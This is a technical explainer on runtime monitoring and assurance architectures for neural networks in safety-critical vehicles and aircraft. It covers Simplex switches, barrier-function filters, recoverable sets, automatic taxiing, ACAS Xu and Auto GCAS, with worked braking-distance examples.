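Some two-channel systems provide no redundancy. Fenn and colleagues discuss designs that send some inputs to a network and the rest to a conventional channel, such as a lookup table. Only one channel handles each input, so the network must still meet the full safety requirements.

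In automated driving, a monitor often tests a planned path against a model of the car's surroundings. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023), a survey and redesign of such architectures, explains that if the monitor uses the primary channel's own model and a pedestrian is missing from it, a path straight through the pedestrian will pass the check.

The choice of processor for the monitor also matters. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026) present *SafeDSE*, a tool that chooses safety arrangements and processor layouts together. They note that a checker on the same core as the function it checks covers only systematic faults, and that it needs another core to cover random hardware faults. The checker also takes computing time, which can make the whole application too slow. They tried several rules for picking the arrangement before the layout on nine benchmark problems.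 Under conservative cost assumptions, every rule sometimes failed or cost more than choosing both at once.

The backup channel is poorly suited to neural networks, because a network can produce a wrong output with high confidence and without signalling a failure. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of disengagements (interruptions of automated driving) in supervised road tests. It attributed only 14 per cent of them to faults and 69 per cent to *functional insufficiencies*, meaning limitations of a function that lead to dangerous behaviour in particular circumstances. A backup that takes over only after a fault would have missed most of these disengagements.

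Adding a monitor to the backup addresses this, but it makes false alarms dangerous. If the monitor's perception system reports a ghost object, the fallback may brake hard in front of following traffic. One remedy in the survey is to restrict the main planner to space that both perception systems classify as free. The car then steers around most ghost objects instead of making an emergency stop. However, the development of the two perception systems can become intertwined, which weakens the case that they fail separately. Fenn and colleagues also warn that the handover can be a hazard. If the network is steering 5 degrees left and the backup commands 2 degrees right, switching between them jerks the wheel.

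A run-time assurance wrapper has the same basic structure as a monitor with backup, but developers assure the monitors, the switch and the fallbacks together to a higher level than the network. Nesti, Salamini and Marinoni (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested a version on a rotating pendulum and a rover. They ran the network under a general-purpose operating system that they treated as untrustworthy, and put the monitor and backup controller in an isolated domain where a real-time operating system can run. This isolation can stop a crash in the network's software from also crashing the monitor.

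Wrappers tend to accumulate components. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues sketched a wrapper for a network that guides an aircraft towards a runway. It had monitors for brief hardware errors, uncertain predictions and sudden changes in the output, a conventional check of the runway's outline in perspective, and a redundant copy of the system. Two of the monitors relied on further neural networks. They concluded that a real implementation would be extremely difficult, and that only the most valuable uses of neural networks would justify the effort.

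A self-checking pair does not need a conventional test. But as with paired processors, a disagreement does not show which network is wrong. Hanselaar and colleagues also point out that different perception systems often disagree over things that do not matter.

A second network can improve availability instead of checking the first. The Smart Eye has one network that finds surfaces and markings, mainly by infrared, and another that finds lights, mainly with an image amplifier. Either set of objects is enough for the decision to descend. If each network independently found nothing in 1 of 100 approaches, both would find nothing in 1 of 10,000. If the decision required both sets, it could not be made in about 2 of 100. Protection against wrong matches comes from a database of the known positions of each runway's lights and markings.

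### Where the monitor takes its data

A monitor that reads the network's inputs can reject an unsuitable image before the network processes it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built two such monitors for a network that locates runways in images. One uses measured position and attitude to check that the aircraft is inside a defined landing corridor, a simple rule that engineers can verify. The other measures each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are), and rejects images with extreme values compared with the training images. If the limits on each measure exclude 1 per cent of ordinary images, the four measures together reject between 1 and 4 per cent of them. The corridor check could not detect the fog, blur and noise that Dario and colleagues added to their test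 images, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same.

Any input monitor can pass an ordinary image that the network then misreads. An output monitor checks the network's actual answer, but someone has to define which answers are safe. Steering two degrees to the right may be correct on a bend and fatal on a bridge, and a monitor with no information about the road cannot distinguish the two cases. A monitor that reads both inputs and outputs solves this problem, but it is more complicated and must match each output to the image it came from. If the network and the monitor run at different speeds, the monitor may compare an output with an image from a different moment.

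Fenn and colleagues also consider giving the monitor its own sensor, for instance to detect poor light when the network was trained only on bright scenes. Such a monitor keeps working when the camera fails, but it needs extra equipment and covers only conditions that engineers already know to be harmful. They report an opposing view, from a proposal called model-centred assurance, that the primary channel will always have the better sensors and the monitor should share them. The better choice probably depends on what the monitor has to measure. A cheap light meter can detect dusk, but detecting a pedestrian may require the vehicle's best camera.

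Cofer's list of monitor types also includes monitors of the network's internal activity and of the vehicle's state. The internal activity may show patterns linked to poor performance, though interpreting them usually takes another learned model. The vehicle's state, such as its position on a runway, reveals a problem whatever the cause, but sometimes too late to act.

### Where the untrusted part ends

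Most networks come with ordinary software that crops, rescales and normalises the input and tidies the output. Much of this work, such as checking ranges and handling missing values, resembles what a monitor does, so designers may be tempted to put the monitor in the same block and feed it the processed input.

Fenn and colleagues explain why giving the monitor pictures from the network's cropping program defeats the purpose of monitoring. Suppose a bug in that program shifts every picture sideways by the equivalent of one metre on the ground. The network then places the aircraft on the centreline when it is a metre to the left. A monitor that looks for the line in the same shifted picture gets the same answer and accepts it. The monitor can be no more trustworthy than the cropping program, so either it drops to the assurance level of the untrusted block or the developers raise the whole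 block, including the network, to the monitor's level.

Drawing the boundary tightly around the network avoids the conflict, but all the software before and after the network may then need the monitor's assurance level. Fenn and colleagues describe a compromise that splits the pre-processing. A small, highly assured program performs the safety-critical steps and supplies both channels, while routine steps such as normalisation stay on the network's side at a lower assurance level.

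A monitor can sometimes safely use the output of a learned function, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) requires that function to be independent of the one the monitor covers. For example, a safety layer that protects against missed obstacles in driving could use a learned lane detector to decide whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. The paper proves that the guarantee against faults in the monitored function stays the same, but that guarantee doesn't cover lane errors. If the lane detector wrongly places a stopped lorry in the next lane, the safety layer may ignore the lorry, so the lane detector needs its own safety argument.

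### Replacing an uncertain value

Instead of blocking a doubtful estimate, a system can replace it with a pessimistic one. Fenn and colleagues call this *value overriding*. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, developed it for vehicles that follow one another closely. The safe gap depends partly on how quickly the leader can stop. If only tyre grip limits its braking, its stopping distance from speed v is

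$$d = \frac{v^2}{2g\mu}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyre and road. At 80 km/h, the leader stops in 22.9 metres if μ is 1.1, the highest value in the study, and in 31.5 metres if μ is 0.8. A follower that knows the road is at 0.8 can therefore drive 8.6 metres closer than one that has to assume 1.1.

In the design, a learned model estimates μ and the probability that the estimate is too low. An *uncertainty supervisor* replaces the estimate with 1.1 whenever that probability exceeds a fixed limit. A *safety margin selector* receives the probability that each possible value is too low and picks one that is just safe enough. Adaptive versions of both relax the limit when the situation seems less risky. In the simulation, they allowed an error probability of 1 in 100,000 when a driver was supervising and 1 in a million otherwise.

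With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the average gap was 14.67 metres under the worst-case assumption, 12.65 metres with the supervisor, 10.64 with the margin selector and 10.36 with the adaptive margin selector. These gains are probably optimistic, because the simulation calculated the uncertainty from the same distribution that described the friction. This guaranteed that its uncertainty estimates were correct, but a real network can report low uncertainty even when its output is wrong.

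Groß and colleagues justify value overriding by arguing that worst-case assumptions make performance unacceptable, especially in low-risk situations. Fenn and colleagues object on principle. Aviation's rules for fail-safe design call for safety margins to cover adverse conditions that nobody has defined or foreseen, and value overriding gives up part of that margin to improve performance. Small reductions in many connected systems can add up until an operation that everyone presumes safe carries much more risk than regulators approved. The adaptive versions also have to recognise low-risk situations, which may be the same perception problem that needed checking.

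The objection is strongest against the adaptive limit, which gained only 27 centimetres over the fixed limit in the simulation, so a designer could drop it and lose little. The other versions still reduce the margin, and Fenn and colleagues doubt that regulators would accept the pattern for critical aircraft functions.

Value overriding also needs a worst-case value to fall back on. Friction has one, but an aircraft's sideways position on a runway does not. A controller that assumes the aircraft is too far left will steer it right, which is dangerous if it is already too far right.

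### Automatic taxiing

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) studies an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network with more than two million parameters uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A conventional controller converts these estimates into steering. The aircraft should stay within 2 metres of the centreline, and the accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports simulator tests of an experimental Boeing system for the same task, in which the aircraft left the runway entirely under some conditions.

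Stopping the output is not safe here, because an aircraft without steering commands keeps rolling. That rules out a single channel and a monitor that only blocks the output. At taxiing speed, however, the aircraft can brake to a halt as a fallback.

The network cannot be relied on to trigger the brakes itself. Asaadi and colleagues compared its estimates with the aircraft's true position in the simulator. A network trained in clear weather and tested under an overcast sky detected only 1 per cent of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 metres off the line. This rules out a backup channel that depends on self-diagnosis, and it counts against a self-checking pair, because two networks trained in clear weather might both fail under cloud.

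Checking the neural network's output is easier than doing its task. Cofer's demonstration for the aerospace company Collins estimates the distance from the centreline in three ways without a neural network: from GPS velocity, from conventional line detection in camera images, and from inertial sensors. A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence.

Interruptions are tolerable but disruptive, because a stopped aircraft blocks the runway. Asaadi and colleagues' monitor rejects the situation when it calculates at least a 30 per cent chance that the aircraft is outside the 2-metre limit. They chose this threshold to prevent overruns without stopping the aircraft too often. Under the overcast sky, the monitor detected 99 per cent of the excursions but raised a false alarm in 20 per cent of the safe cases. Cofer's system reduces needless stops by adding a command to slow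 down between "normal" and "halt". Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network time to improve its estimate.

These answers lead to a run-time assurance wrapper with separate sensors, a switch that developers can prove correct, and braking as the fallback. Cofer's team built this arrangement and deliberately tested it with a network trained only on morning images. When the network had to steer the aircraft at four in the afternoon, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This shows that the mechanism can work, but a few simulated runs cannot establish how often it would fail.

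Obscured centreline markings are a weak point because they would affect both the network and the line detector. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists them among the causes of a taxiing excursion. GPS would still work, but Cofer's monitor adds up velocity readings, so small errors accumulate. An error of 5 centimetres per second in the sideways velocity produces a position error of 2 metres after 40 seconds. The design corrects this drift with the line detector whenever the line is visible. If the markings stay hidden for much longer than 40 seconds, the aircraft has to stop.

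## Checking control commands

Braking protects the taxiing aircraft only while enough runway remains to stop. A channel that checks control commands must therefore reject a dangerous command while the fallback can still work, often well before any problem is visible.

### Safe states and recoverable states

A vehicle's *state* is the set of numbers needed to predict its motion, such as its position and speed. The *safe set* contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is still in the safe set, but no brakes could stop it in time.

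The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system in the safe set from then on. It depends on the fallback. A car that can only brake has a smaller recoverable set than one that can also steer around an obstacle. (Usage varies: Hobbs and colleagues call the first set the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for states that will stay safe.)

These two sets make the Simplex rule exact. The switch accepts the network's command only if the next state is still recoverable. Let F(x, u) be the state one time step after a system in state x receives command u, and let R be the recoverable set. The switch passes the network's command u if F(x, u) is in R, and otherwise passes the fallback's command.

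This keeps the system safe if it starts in R. Suppose the system is in R. If the checking channel accepts the command, the next state is in R, because that is what the channel tested. If it rejects the command, the fallback acts, and the next state is in R by the definition of R. The system therefore never leaves R, and every state in R is safe. The proof uses no facts about the network, so it holds whatever the network outputs.

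It does rely on several other things:

- The system starts in a recoverable state.
- The model F matches the real vehicle or errs on the cautious side.
- The checking channel knows the true state, although perception may get it wrong.
- The check and the switch finish within the time step, and the vehicle does nothing unsafe between two checks.
- The fallback performs as well as the developers assumed when they calculated R.
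- The network has no other route to the actuators.

### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle in a straight line at speed v. The network can command an acceleration of at most a, and the fallback brakes at b. The total delay T runs from one measurement to the moment when the brakes take hold after the next check. In the worst case the car accelerates throughout the delay. It covers vT + aT²/2, reaches a speed of v + aT, and then needs its full braking distance. The required gap is

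$$d = vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}$$

If the car is moving at 20 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 0.3-second delay, it travels 6.1 metres before it starts braking. It is then moving at 20.6 m/s and, braking at 6 m/s², needs another 35.4 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 41.5 metres. Without the delay it would need 33.3 metres, so the delay adds about 8 metres.

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved a rule that rearranges the same formula. The robot may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the gap exceeds d. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to confirm that a robot following this rule never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof treats speed, braking and delay as symbols, so it covers all their values. It also covers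 curved paths.

The robot needs more room around moving obstacles. If an obstacle may approach at up to speed V, the gap must also include the distance it covers while the robot is stopping. For a cyclist riding towards the car at 5 m/s, this adds about 19 metres, for a total of 60. The guarantee is also weaker, because it ensures only that the robot will be standing still if a collision occurs, so a car that stops on a level crossing satisfies it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved a stricter version, in which the robot leaves other vehicles enough room to stop.

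### When the brakes are weaker than assumed

If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the required gap rises from 41.5 to about 77 metres. If the checking program still assumes 6 m/s² and calls for the brakes at a gap of 41.5 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 14.6 m/s, or about 52 km/h. The program has correctly followed a wrong specification, as it did with the wrong speed units.

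Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list many reasons why braking can fall short, including ice, worn tyres and overheated or wet brakes. Braking is also weaker in bends, because tyres that are turning the car have less grip left for stopping it. On a descent, gravity works against the brakes. With the same tyres, braking of 6 m/s² on the flat falls to about 5 m/s² on a 10 per cent descent, which increases the required gap to 48.5 metres.

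The paper examines Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye that includes a minimum distance to the car in front. The RSS formula resembles the one above but subtracts the distance the leading car needs to stop. For two cars at 25 m/s, the follower needs a gap of about 40 metres if both have good brakes and a dry road. If the follower is on ice and the leader is not, the gap grows to about 727 metres. A program that always assumed the worst case would be safe but would make the car useless on an ordinary motorway.

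Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to work, into many small parts. One part might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another a hill with patches of ice. Each has its own limits on braking, and the developers prove the distance rule separately for each. The car could still select the wrong part, so that choice needs as much assurance as the distance rule. If a neural network wrongly chose "dry road" from a camera image, the error could again lead to a collision.

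They also found a flaw in the original RSS formula, which compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose the rear car is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 9 m/s², while the front car is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Both need 50 metres to stop, so if they start braking at once, the formula allows them to begin bumper to bumper. But the rear car is faster for the first two seconds and would gain 10 metres, so it would hit the car in front. The corrected formula also checks the moment when the two speeds are equal.

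### Finding the recoverable set

The recoverable set has a simple formula for a car on a straight road, but not for most systems. One of the two approaches that Hobbs and colleagues distinguish is to calculate a region in advance, which makes the check at run time fast. For complicated systems, this calculation can become impractical, and the methods that work often give a region much smaller than the true recoverable set. The system then takes control away from the network in states that were recoverable.

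The alternative is to simulate the fallback at run time. For each command, the checking channel predicts the next state and then what the fallback would do from there. It accepts the command if the whole predicted path is safe and ends in a state where the system can stay indefinitely. This may be a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. The method works better in changing surroundings, but a long prediction is more sensitive to errors in the model. The simulation also checks only separate points along the path, so it could miss a brief collision that happens between two checked points.

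When the state or the model is uncertain, simulating a single path is not enough, but the channel can calculate *reachable sets*, which contain every state the system might be in at each future moment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes real-time reachability as a concrete basis for deciding whether to switch. The calculation has to finish within the time step, and greater uncertainty produces larger sets, which makes the channel reject more commands.

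### Switching or filtering

A switch passes either the network's command or the fallback's. If it returns control to the network as soon as the state allows, the network may repeat the same error, causing the brakes to go on and off rapidly. This *chatter* wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A *latched* switch prevents it by keeping the fallback in control until a release condition is met, such as the vehicle coming to a standstill.

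A *safety filter* instead changes the command as little as possible. The usual method relies on a *control barrier function* h(x), which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast h can fall:

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here f describes how the state changes without any command, and g describes the effect of the command u. The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. Far from the edge, h may therefore fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross. Of all the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the network's command:

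$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{network}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the inequality above}$$

U is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out. The optimisation problem is a *quadratic program*, a type that computers can solve quickly.

For the car, ignoring the delay, h can be the gap minus the braking distance, d − v²/(2b). If α multiplies h by a constant γ, the inequality becomes

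$$u \;\le\; b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

The table shows the result for a speed of 20 m/s, a braking deceleration of 6 m/s², and a network command to accelerate at 2 m/s². Negative numbers mean braking.

| Gap (m) | Switch | Filter, γ = 1 per second | Filter, γ = 4 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| 35 | 2 | −5.5 | −4 |
| 33.3 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

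The filter corrects the network early and gently when γ is low, and behaves more like a switch when γ is high. So "as little as possible" refers to the size of each correction, and a filter may correct the network much more often than a switch would.

The filter works only if some available command always satisfies the inequality. For the car, full braking always does. For other systems, Hobbs and colleagues say the key challenge is finding a large enough set of states with this property. The inequality must also include the command, so the gap alone would not work as h. Its rate of change depends on the current speed, not on the acceleration the network commands. Filters need more computing than switches, and the optimisation program becomes part of the trusted channel. A switch is probably easier to verify if an occasional hard stop is acceptable.

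Some developers train a network to provide a barrier function instead of searching for one, which puts a learned function back into the trusted channel. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that such a function stops being valid when conditions change. The function takes higher values closer to danger and should not rise on average. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. At each step it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the function has risen and below 1 if it has fallen. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent per run, the alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. If every step multiplied the score by 1.1, the alarm would sound after 32 steps.

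In a test on a robot policy that acts on images and written instructions, the monitor and a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and added only 0.43 milliseconds per step. The 5 per cent limit applies to false alarms, not missed detections. An alarm shows only that the learned function no longer fits the observed motion, which may happen long before any danger or too late to avoid it.

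### Returning control and retraining

According to Nesti and colleagues, engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new controllers safely and updating control software while a system was running. If a new controller failed a test, it made sense to leave it off until someone had examined it, but a delivery robot that stopped permanently after one bad command would be of little use.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control to the network and a way to retrain it while the fallback is in control. During that time the network keeps proposing commands, which are not executed. A training program simulates what each command would have done and penalises those that would have led to an unrecoverable state. Retraining cannot weaken the safety guarantee, because the switch still checks every command.

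In a test of the design, a simulated rover had to reach a target among twelve obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake. The design adds a margin of 0.21 metres, so the fallback takes over when the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between the two distances prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

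The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining steps. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its fallback from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of these runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 and reached the target in 970. Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less, presumably because few of them covered the situations in which the network was failing. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the test provides little evidence of how much the rover would improve somewhere new.

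The second case was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. It cannot remove excess insulin, so the fallback can only turn off the pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback activated in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

In a separate experiment on balancing a pendulum, the networks' behavior depended heavily on how the training program treated rejected commands. Some networks trained behind a filter that replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's and recorded only the replacement. When the researchers removed the filter, these networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks that received a penalty for their own bad commands did so in none. A network trained behind a safety filter may therefore come to rely on it.

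### A fallback that nobody has verified

Ordinary Simplex needs a fallback that developers have verified in advance. That is feasible when the fallback only has to brake a car, but much harder when it has to keep fifteen aircraft on crossing paths apart. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the fallback's plan at run time instead of requiring the fallback to be verified in advance.

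At each step the network proposes one command, and the fallback completes the plan by adding more commands that should bring the system to a state where it stays safe. A trusted program simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the program stores it and carries out the first command, which is the network's. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the program carries out the next command from the last plan it stored. The system therefore always has a plan that has passed the check. The proof is the same step-by-step argument as before, with "a safe plan is in storage" in place of "the state is recoverable". It requires a safe plan at the start and a correct checking program, but it holds even if the network and the fallback are both wrong.

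In the larger case study, F-16 aircraft start on a circle and fly straight towards the opposite side. The fallback uses neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other when these networks were used alone. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both approaches were safe, but the networks alone caused much wider detours. The closest distance between aircraft was 5,342 feet with the networks alone and 1,600 feet with Black-Box Simplex. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone led to a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the closest pair 1,500.5 feet apart.

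A margin of half a foot is enough only if the simulation matches the real aircraft almost perfectly. For the aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues simulated single paths with no wind or sensor error. They did allow for uncertainty in a simpler study with seven robots, where calculating the reachable sets took about 2 milliseconds. The aircraft simulation could also be too slow. Their program simulates one aircraft 55 times faster than real time and makes a decision every two seconds. A single processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead, which is probably too little to show that they would all turn clear. The system would then keep rejecting the network's commands and flying its stored plan, which is safe but loses the benefit of having the network.

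### Proving that the switch works

The argument for the acceptance rule is short, but details of an actual design can invalidate it. The monitor checks at intervals, the vehicle keeps moving between checks, and control may pass back and forth. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, describes a NASA method for proving such designs safe in the PVS theorem prover. Developers can treat the network as a black box and make very few assumptions about it, such as a maximum speed.

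The method splits the proof into three parts. The developers choose a *handover condition*, a statement about the state that must hold whenever the fallback takes over. They then prove that:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor allows the network to run or the handover condition holds.
2. From any safe state, whatever the network does before the next check, the system stays safe, and at that check either the monitor still allows the network to run or the handover condition holds.
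3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the fallback keeps the system safe.

The theorem prover has already confirmed that these three facts make the whole system safe, so developers do not have to repeat that proof for each design. If control can return to the network, they must also show that the monitor allows the network to run at that point.

One of the paper's examples is a drone that must stay inside a circular area. The network flies the drone inside an inner circle. When the drone enters the ring around that circle, the fallback turns it towards the centre and flies it back. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can fly between two checks plus the diameter of its turn. If the drone can fly at up to 10 m/s in each of two perpendicular directions, turns at half a radian per second and is checked every half second, the ring must be about 64 metres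 wide. The inner circle needs a radius of more than 80 metres, because otherwise the turn could go around the centre and the drone might never point at it.

In another example, one drone follows another. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that it held only if the time between checks stayed below a certain limit, which depends on the drones' speed range and braking. Tests with frequent checks might never have revealed this. The proofs still depend on the model of motion. The model for the drone in the circular area assumes two-dimensional flight without wind, so a real drone would need a wider ring.

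### Networks that propose many commands

Some networks propose another command if the checking channel rejects the first. Retries are harmless with the braking formula, because every command the formula accepts is recoverable. They become dangerous with a statistical check, such as a learned critic or random simulations, because the check sometimes accepts an unsafe command and each retry adds another chance of that error.

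Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show how quickly the risk grows. In their example every available command is unsafe, and the test wrongly accepts each one with a probability of 5 per cent. The network submits commands until one passes. If the errors are independent, the probability that an unsafe command passes within ten attempts is

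$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

After fifty attempts, the probability is 92 per cent. Trying different commands is enough to cause this, even if the network is not malicious. If the errors are not independent, the probability after ten attempts can range from 5 per cent, when the test errs on either all ten commands or none, to 50 per cent, when it never errs on more than one.

The remedy is to certify a whole set of commands. Before considering any proposal, the checking channel determines which commands it would accept in the current situation. The developers then limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe command. The channel does not need to list the commands. For the car, it can define the set by the highest acceleration it will accept.

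Wan and colleagues prove that no weaker condition can guarantee safety for every possible network. An unsafe command can be carried out only if the set contains one, and the worst possible network always selects an unsafe command when the set contains one. The highest probability of carrying out an unsafe command in a given step therefore equals the probability that the set contains one. "Unsafe" here means that the developers have not shown the command to be recoverable, so carrying it out does not necessarily cause an accident.

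The network must not be able to add unsafe commands to the set. Skipping the check whenever the network reported high confidence would remove the guarantee, because the network could then get any command through.

Over a whole journey, the risks of the individual steps add up. Let ᾱₜ be the limit on the probability that the set at step t contains an unsafe command. Let η be the probability that the developers' own safety argument fails, for instance because the fallback does not work as they proved. Then

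$$P(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{N} \bar{\alpha}_t + \eta$$

where N is the number of steps. A car that checks ten commands a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Even if each carries a risk of only one in a million, the sum allows a 3.6 per cent chance of a violation every hour.

A second version of the bound avoids most of this sum by separating uncertainty about the state from errors in the check. The channel keeps a region that should contain the true state, and accepts only commands that are safe for every state in it. Let Γ be the probability that the true state falls outside the region at any time during the journey, and εₜ the probability that the check itself goes wrong at step t. The bound becomes

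$$P(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{N} \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

If the check is a fixed calculation that always gives the correct result, every εₜ is zero and only Γ + η remains. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the state and keeping the check deterministic. Classical Simplex is the special case in which the channel has the exact state, so only η remains. Barrier-function filters also avoid the problem with retries, because their inequality defines a set of acceptable commands.

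The region has to cover all the measurements jointly. If a state consists of 13 independent numbers, each with a 95 per cent interval, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51 per cent of the time.

Neither bound depends on any property of the network, so developers can retrain or replace it, even during a journey, without a new safety argument. The theorems thus give precise conditions for the advantage that Hobbs and colleagues claim for run-time assurance. But they do not show how to find the recoverable commands or make Γ and η small enough, which is most of the work for a function with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

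A second theorem concerns situations that the sensors can barely tell apart. Suppose that accelerating is safe on a clear road and unsafe if there is a barrier ahead, and that the two look similar in fog. Let ᾱ be the limit on the probability of accepting an unsafe set when the barrier is there, and β the limit on the probability of refusing to accelerate when the road is clear. Let δ measure how different the sensor readings are in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Then

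$$\bar{\alpha} + \beta + \delta \;\ge\; 1$$

If δ is 0.1 and the developers allow a risk of 1 per cent, β must be at least 0.89, so the car must refuse a safe acceleration at least 89 per cent of the time. A better check cannot avoid this, because the sensors do not supply the information it would need. The developers can add a better sensor, show in advance that no barrier can be there, choose a command that is safe in both cases (such as driving slowly), or hand over to the fallback.

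### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which rescued the student pilot over Arizona, shows how designers handled the conflict between safety and avoiding interruptions. The US Air Force's F-16s received it in autumn 2014. The system continually simulates its only recovery manoeuvre, a roll and 5 g pull-up, and compares the predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system takes over, then returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear.

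The designers ranked preventing collisions only third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot predicted that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

In a 1995 study of when an intervention counts as interference, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground, because an attentive pilot would already have pulled up by then. An aircraft descending at about 900 feet a second, as in the dive over Arizona, loses some 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

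The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or if a supporting subsystem has failed. Pilots can choose smaller margins for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or turn the system off. Each of these choices allows some missed detections but reduces false alarms and the harm from a recovery at the wrong time.

Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more when they knew it was 98 per cent reliable. If that means it fails in one emergency out of fifty, it greatly improves the chances of a pilot who has lost consciousness, and such emergencies are rare. But a neural network that headed for the ground once in every hundred flights would still crash about once in 5,000 flights with the same protection.

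## Checking a network against a complete lookup table

A recoverability test cannot show that a command is the right one, because most tasks have no list of right answers. Such a list does exist for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu), designed for unmanned aircraft, looks up its advice in tables that its developers calculated in advance. The tables are too large for current avionics, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them. Developers can compare every network output with the tables before the aircraft flies.

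### The tables and the networks that replace them

Once a second, ACAS Xu takes seven inputs: the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft (the *intruder*), both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its lookup tables hold a score for every advisory at every point on a grid of possible encounters. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 90 million points in each of five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table takes up 944 MB, but a recent flight-management computer has 512 MB of memory in total.

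A set of 45 small networks can replace the tables and take up about a thousandth of the space, but the networks make mistakes. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they ran the networks to find which earlier encounters could have led there. They found encounters that began outside the system's range but ended in a near-collision, even with perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flew straight.

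A network can have high average accuracy and still make many such errors. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the networks and found that they matched the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of the points where the right answer was "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of the points where it was a turn. Beyond 10,000 feet, about 95 per cent of the tables' advisories are "clear of conflict", so a program that always gave that answer would be about 95 per cent accurate there.

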